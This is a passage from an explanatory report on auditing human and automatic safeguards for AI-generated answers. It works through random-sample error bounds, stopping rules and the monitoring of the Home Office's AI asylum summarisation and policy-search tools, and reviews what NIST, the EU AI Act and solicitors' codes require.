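| AI with leaflets alone | 93.0% | 0 of 62 | 15 of 151 |
| Pharmacist and AI | 97.2% | 1 of 62 | 5 of 151 |

The study mainly compares the pharmacist alone with the pharmacist and AI together, but the AI alone was the better single reviewer. Compared with the AI, the pair's only advantage was fewer false alarms (5 instead of 15), and it missed one faulty prescription that the AI had caught. In this sample, adding the pharmacist would have helped a hospital a good deal if it also wanted to reduce needless queries to doctors, but not if it cared mainly about missed errors. The sample contained no dangerous drug interactions, so the AI's perfect record of catching faulty prescriptions doesn't show whether it would catch those.

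The leaflets cut the share of prescriptions for which the AI's review contained a hallucination from 19.7% to 4.7%, but the researchers measured this only when the AI worked without a pharmacist. The study would have been much more informative with two more groups, one in which pharmacists worked with an AI that had no leaflets and one in which they saw the AI's alerts without the evidence.

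## Checking the safeguards after launch and meeting the rules

A test before launch covers one set of questions, one collection of documents, one version of the model and one group of reviewers, and all of these change once the service opens. Users ask questions the test didn't include. Some documents go out of date on a known day, as benefit rates do each April, and others go out of date when an editor moves a condition to a different page. The supplier replaces the model. Reviewers who have seen a month of good drafts may start to read faster.

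Even a better model can upset the other safeguards, because the errors it still makes may be harder for them to catch.

### Auditing answers that nobody flagged

Since complaints reveal few wrong answers, the operator has to draw answers at random, including ones that every safeguard passed, and check them from scratch. If a share $p$ of answers is wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks find no error at all is

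$$(1-p)^n$$

With 30 checks and an error rate of 5%, that is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. A manager who reads 30 answers and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned rather little. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the operator sets the expression to 0.05 and solves for $p$:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No errors in 300 checks puts the error rate below about 1%. The limit rises with each error found.

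| Errors found in 300 random checks | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

Checking 300 random answers estimates the overall error rate about as precisely for a service that gives a million answers as for one that gives ten thousand. The estimate is much less precise for any one kind of question. If a tenth of enquiries concern entitlement, the sample will contain about 30 of them, too few to rule out a 5% error rate. A service should draw a separate sample for each subject where mistakes have serious consequences.

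The limits also assume that the auditor spots every error. If the auditor misses a share $m$ of errors, the limit rises to $3/(n(1-m))$. For 300 checks that find no errors, the limit is 1.5% if the auditor misses 35% of errors and 3% if the auditor misses two thirds, as the doctors in the simulation did. Auditors therefore need the current guidance, a list of the conditions a complete answer must mention, and more time than ordinary reviewers get. They shouldn't see the safeguards' decisions.

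Answers that a reviewer has approved need auditing too. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, reviewers read 1,480 and corrected 364. Of the 1,116 they approved, 196 (18%) were still wrong, compared with 2.8% of the answers that nobody reviewed. An hour of auditing approved answers would therefore find far more errors than an hour of auditing unreviewed ones. But the unreviewed group contains more errors in total (240), and only an audit of that group can measure the automatic check's miss rate.

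That miss rate will be imprecise. In the example, an audit of 300 unreviewed answers might well find eight errors. The check's miss rate could then be anywhere from about 15% to 44%, even if the operator knew exactly how many errors the check had flagged. Pooling several months of audits narrows the range, as long as nothing important has changed over that time.

### A figure for each safeguard

An overall error rate can stay level while one of the safeguards fails. If someone restores the old leaflet to the index, advisers may correct the £151 limit in every draft they see, and the delivered answers will look fine until those advisers are away. Measuring each safeguard separately would show the problem at once.

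| Part of the service | What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Share of questions for which the search finds every decisive passage, in its current version | A person inspects the passages for a random sample |
| Source check | Miss rate and false alarm rate | Audits of flagged and unflagged answers |
| Human review | Share of errors caught | Planted errors, and a second reading of approved answers |
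| Abstention | Share of declined questions that the documents could answer | Audit of declined questions |
| Whole service | Residual error rate | Audit results, weighted by the size of each group |

The operator needs to retest the system before releasing a model update. This means running a fixed set of questions through the old and new versions, with the safeguards on, and resetting any threshold that depended on the old model's scores. If the supplier allows it, the operator can lock the model version in the supplier's settings to prevent unannounced updates. Changes to prompts, the search index or the checker need the same retest. The operator can also run a few questions with known answers every day to catch a broken index before the monthly audit.

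When an error gets through, the operator should record the question, the answer, the passages the model received, the versions of the model and prompt, each safeguard's result and what the reviewer did. The operator can then count how often two safeguards missed the same error. It can also find everyone else who received an answer based on the same bad passage and correct those answers. The operator should also record errors that only the last safeguard caught, because they show where the service relies on a single check.

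### When to stop

The operator should decide before launch what error rate would make it shut the service down, because after launch there will always be a reason to wait for more data. Suppose a 1% error rate is acceptable and 3% is not, and the operator audits 300 answers a month. Stopping at seven or more errors would halt a service with a 3% error rate in about 79% of months. It would wrongly halt a service with a 1% error rate in about 3% of months, or about once every two and a half years. A lower trigger catches problems sooner but causes more needless stops. At five or six errors, the operator could double the sample before deciding.

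Some errors justify suspending answers on a subject without waiting for statistics. If the chatbot gives last year's earnings limit once in April 2027, it will probably do so again the same day. The service should then stop answering questions about earnings and send those users to the guidance or an adviser until someone has found the cause. It can keep answering questions on other subjects.

### Two AI tools in British asylum cases

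The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two AI tools when it decides asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search is a chatbot that finds and summarises the department's notes on the countries people have fled. Both use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. All caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026.

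Much of the public information about their live use comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it has an interest in finding fault. But it worked from ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information responses, and most of its error figures come from the department itself.

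The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers the pilots, which ran between May and December 2024. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Those with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. In a sample of decisions, quality was similar with and without the tools.

During the pilot, however, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The finding that decisions were just as good therefore applies only to summaries that had passed this check. The pilot did not test how caseworkers would cope with faulty summaries, which can now reach them.

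Some of the evaluation's other findings rest on weak evidence. The 23% of users who were not fully confident in the summaries appear to be six of the 26 people who answered the survey. The evidence that caseworkers didn't rely too heavily on the summaries is that none of those interviewed thought they did. Such judgments can be wrong, as the doctors who missed two thirds of the errors in AI drafts mostly thought the drafts were safe. The evaluation openly acknowledged its limits and recommended fixing the tools' known problems before a full launch, monitoring them continuously in the early stages and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards.

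### Live failures and pilot failures

After the launch, the department's experts checked a sample of summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the results for April to July 2026. Of 203 summaries, 22% failed a first assessment. The experts took 56 summaries to a second stage, where 30 failed, or 15% of the original sample.

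| | Pilot, 2024 | Live, first assessment | Live, second assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 | 56 of the 203 |
| Summaries rejected | 9% | 45 (22%) | 30 (15% of 203) |

Open Rights Group describes both live figures as significantly higher than the pilot's. The gap between 9% and 22% is too large to be chance if the sample was random. The gap between 9% and 15% is less certain, because with a sample of 203, the true value of the 15% figure could be between about 10% and 20%.

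The live test also used different standards from the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's explanation that a summary fails if experts find it no use for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. Experts also score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a poor score on this alone doesn't make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The live test could therefore be more lenient on omissions and stricter on summaries that are accurate but unhelpful. The live failure rate is probably no better than the pilot's and may well be worse, but nobody can tell by how much.

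The experts often disagreed, since 26 of the 56 summaries passed on the second review. According to Illingworth, the second stage covers only summaries that failed or were flagged. It can correct false alarms but won't find a bad summary that passed the first time.

Open Rights Group's most quoted figure is that experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries. The department hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced, so the percentage depends on an estimate of 70,000 cases over four months. The tool went live only on 27 April, so the total would be nearer 54,000 and the share nearer 0.4%. The percentage matters less than it seems. If the experts chose the 203 summaries at random, they checked enough to show that the failure rate is far above 1%, but too few to compare nationalities or languages.

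The summaries nobody checked are the more serious problem. If the sample was representative, a failure rate of 15% means caseworkers would have received roughly 8,000 to 10,000 unfit summaries in those months. According to Illingworth, the inbox where they can report problems received seven reports in four months. That would be fewer than one report for every thousand unfit summaries. A stopping level set in advance, even a generous one of 10%, would have forced the department to suspend the tool or explain why it was still using it.

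The policy search tool has even less monitoring. In April 2026, the asylum minister at the time, Norris, told Parliament that experts were still testing it (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. Country guidance changes as wars start and governments fall, so a tool that searches it needs regular retesting at least as much as a summariser does. The department could start soon because it logs every question, as Norris said in another answer the same day in April. Experts could draw 300 of those questions at random, put them to the tool again and compare its answers with the current notes.

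### The department's defence

Ministers rely mainly on the caseworker. Norris told Parliament that nobody can use the summarisation tool to decide a claim, that decision-makers must read all the evidence, and that there are regular quality checks on whether they considered every document submitted.

Illingworth quotes the department as ruling out an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", but the department's own evaluation recommended monitoring them most closely at this stage.

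A rule that caseworkers must read everything is a safeguard if they follow it, but checking whether they considered every document doesn't measure how often they notice that a summary is wrong. Illingworth also points out that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes a little too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster. Still, the saving is about a third of the reviewing time, and the department could find out where it comes from by giving caseworkers practice cases with altered summaries and counting how many they correct from the transcript. The designers left references to the transcript out of the pilot summaries to keep the tool simple, so tracing a doubtful statement took longer than necessary.

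Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that the main decision-making units had spent over two years missing their target for at least 75% of interviews and decisions to earn one of the top two quality scores. Tuckett, the independent inspector of borders and immigration, blames causes including pressure to decide more cases, shortened training and a lack of feedback. Inspectors also struggled to establish who was responsible for quality. They gathered this evidence in 2025, before the summaries arrived, so it doesn't show that the summaries made decisions worse, but it gives little reason to assume that caseworkers will catch the summaries' mistakes.

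Claimants are the people most likely to notice a missing fact, but the department doesn't show them the summary or specifically tell them that it used AI. They can already correct the transcript, and showing them the summary alongside it would add a check that isn't subject to the model's weaknesses or limited by the caseworker's workload.

Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. Its evidence strongly supports the audit. The case for suspension depends more on the risk of harm, since none of these figures shows that a summary led the department to decide a claim wrongly. The group also overstates the problem when it says the summaries have "no quality assurance", since its own figures come from the department's checks. However, the live service lacks the pilot's check of every summary before use.

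### What the rules ask for

Rules on human review differ in how much proof they demand, so a service may comply with them and still have reviewers who miss most errors. Of these, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, published in 2024 by the US standards agency NIST, asks for the most relevant evidence. It recommends checking sources and citations before launch and during use, recording errors and near misses, and tracking the results of people and AI working together. It also recommends a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risks. An organisation that followed all this would learn whether its reviewers catch errors, but the profile is voluntary and sets no minimum catch rate.

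Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

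These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 requires oversight that is capable of working, so naming an overseer isn't enough, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Other articles require accuracy figures for the system, as well as monitoring after launch, and a provider could include reviewers' results in that monitoring.

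The Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications, with an exception for some preparatory tasks that might cover a summariser. The Act doesn't bind the Home Office, because Britain is outside the EU. The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* reports a legal opinion, commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, that the department's use of the tools is "likely to be unlawful". None of these sources reports that a court has adopted this view.

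Solicitors in England and Wales are bound by codes of conduct that take precedence over the Solicitors Regulation Authority's June 2026 guidance. The codes hold solicitors accountable for work that others do under their supervision, and require firms to supervise clients' matters effectively and keep records that demonstrate compliance. A firm therefore needs evidence of its supervision, but the codes don't require a test of how many errors a supervisor finds. They also forbid solicitors to mislead the court, so an invented case is unacceptable in a filing even if a partner has signed the review sheet.
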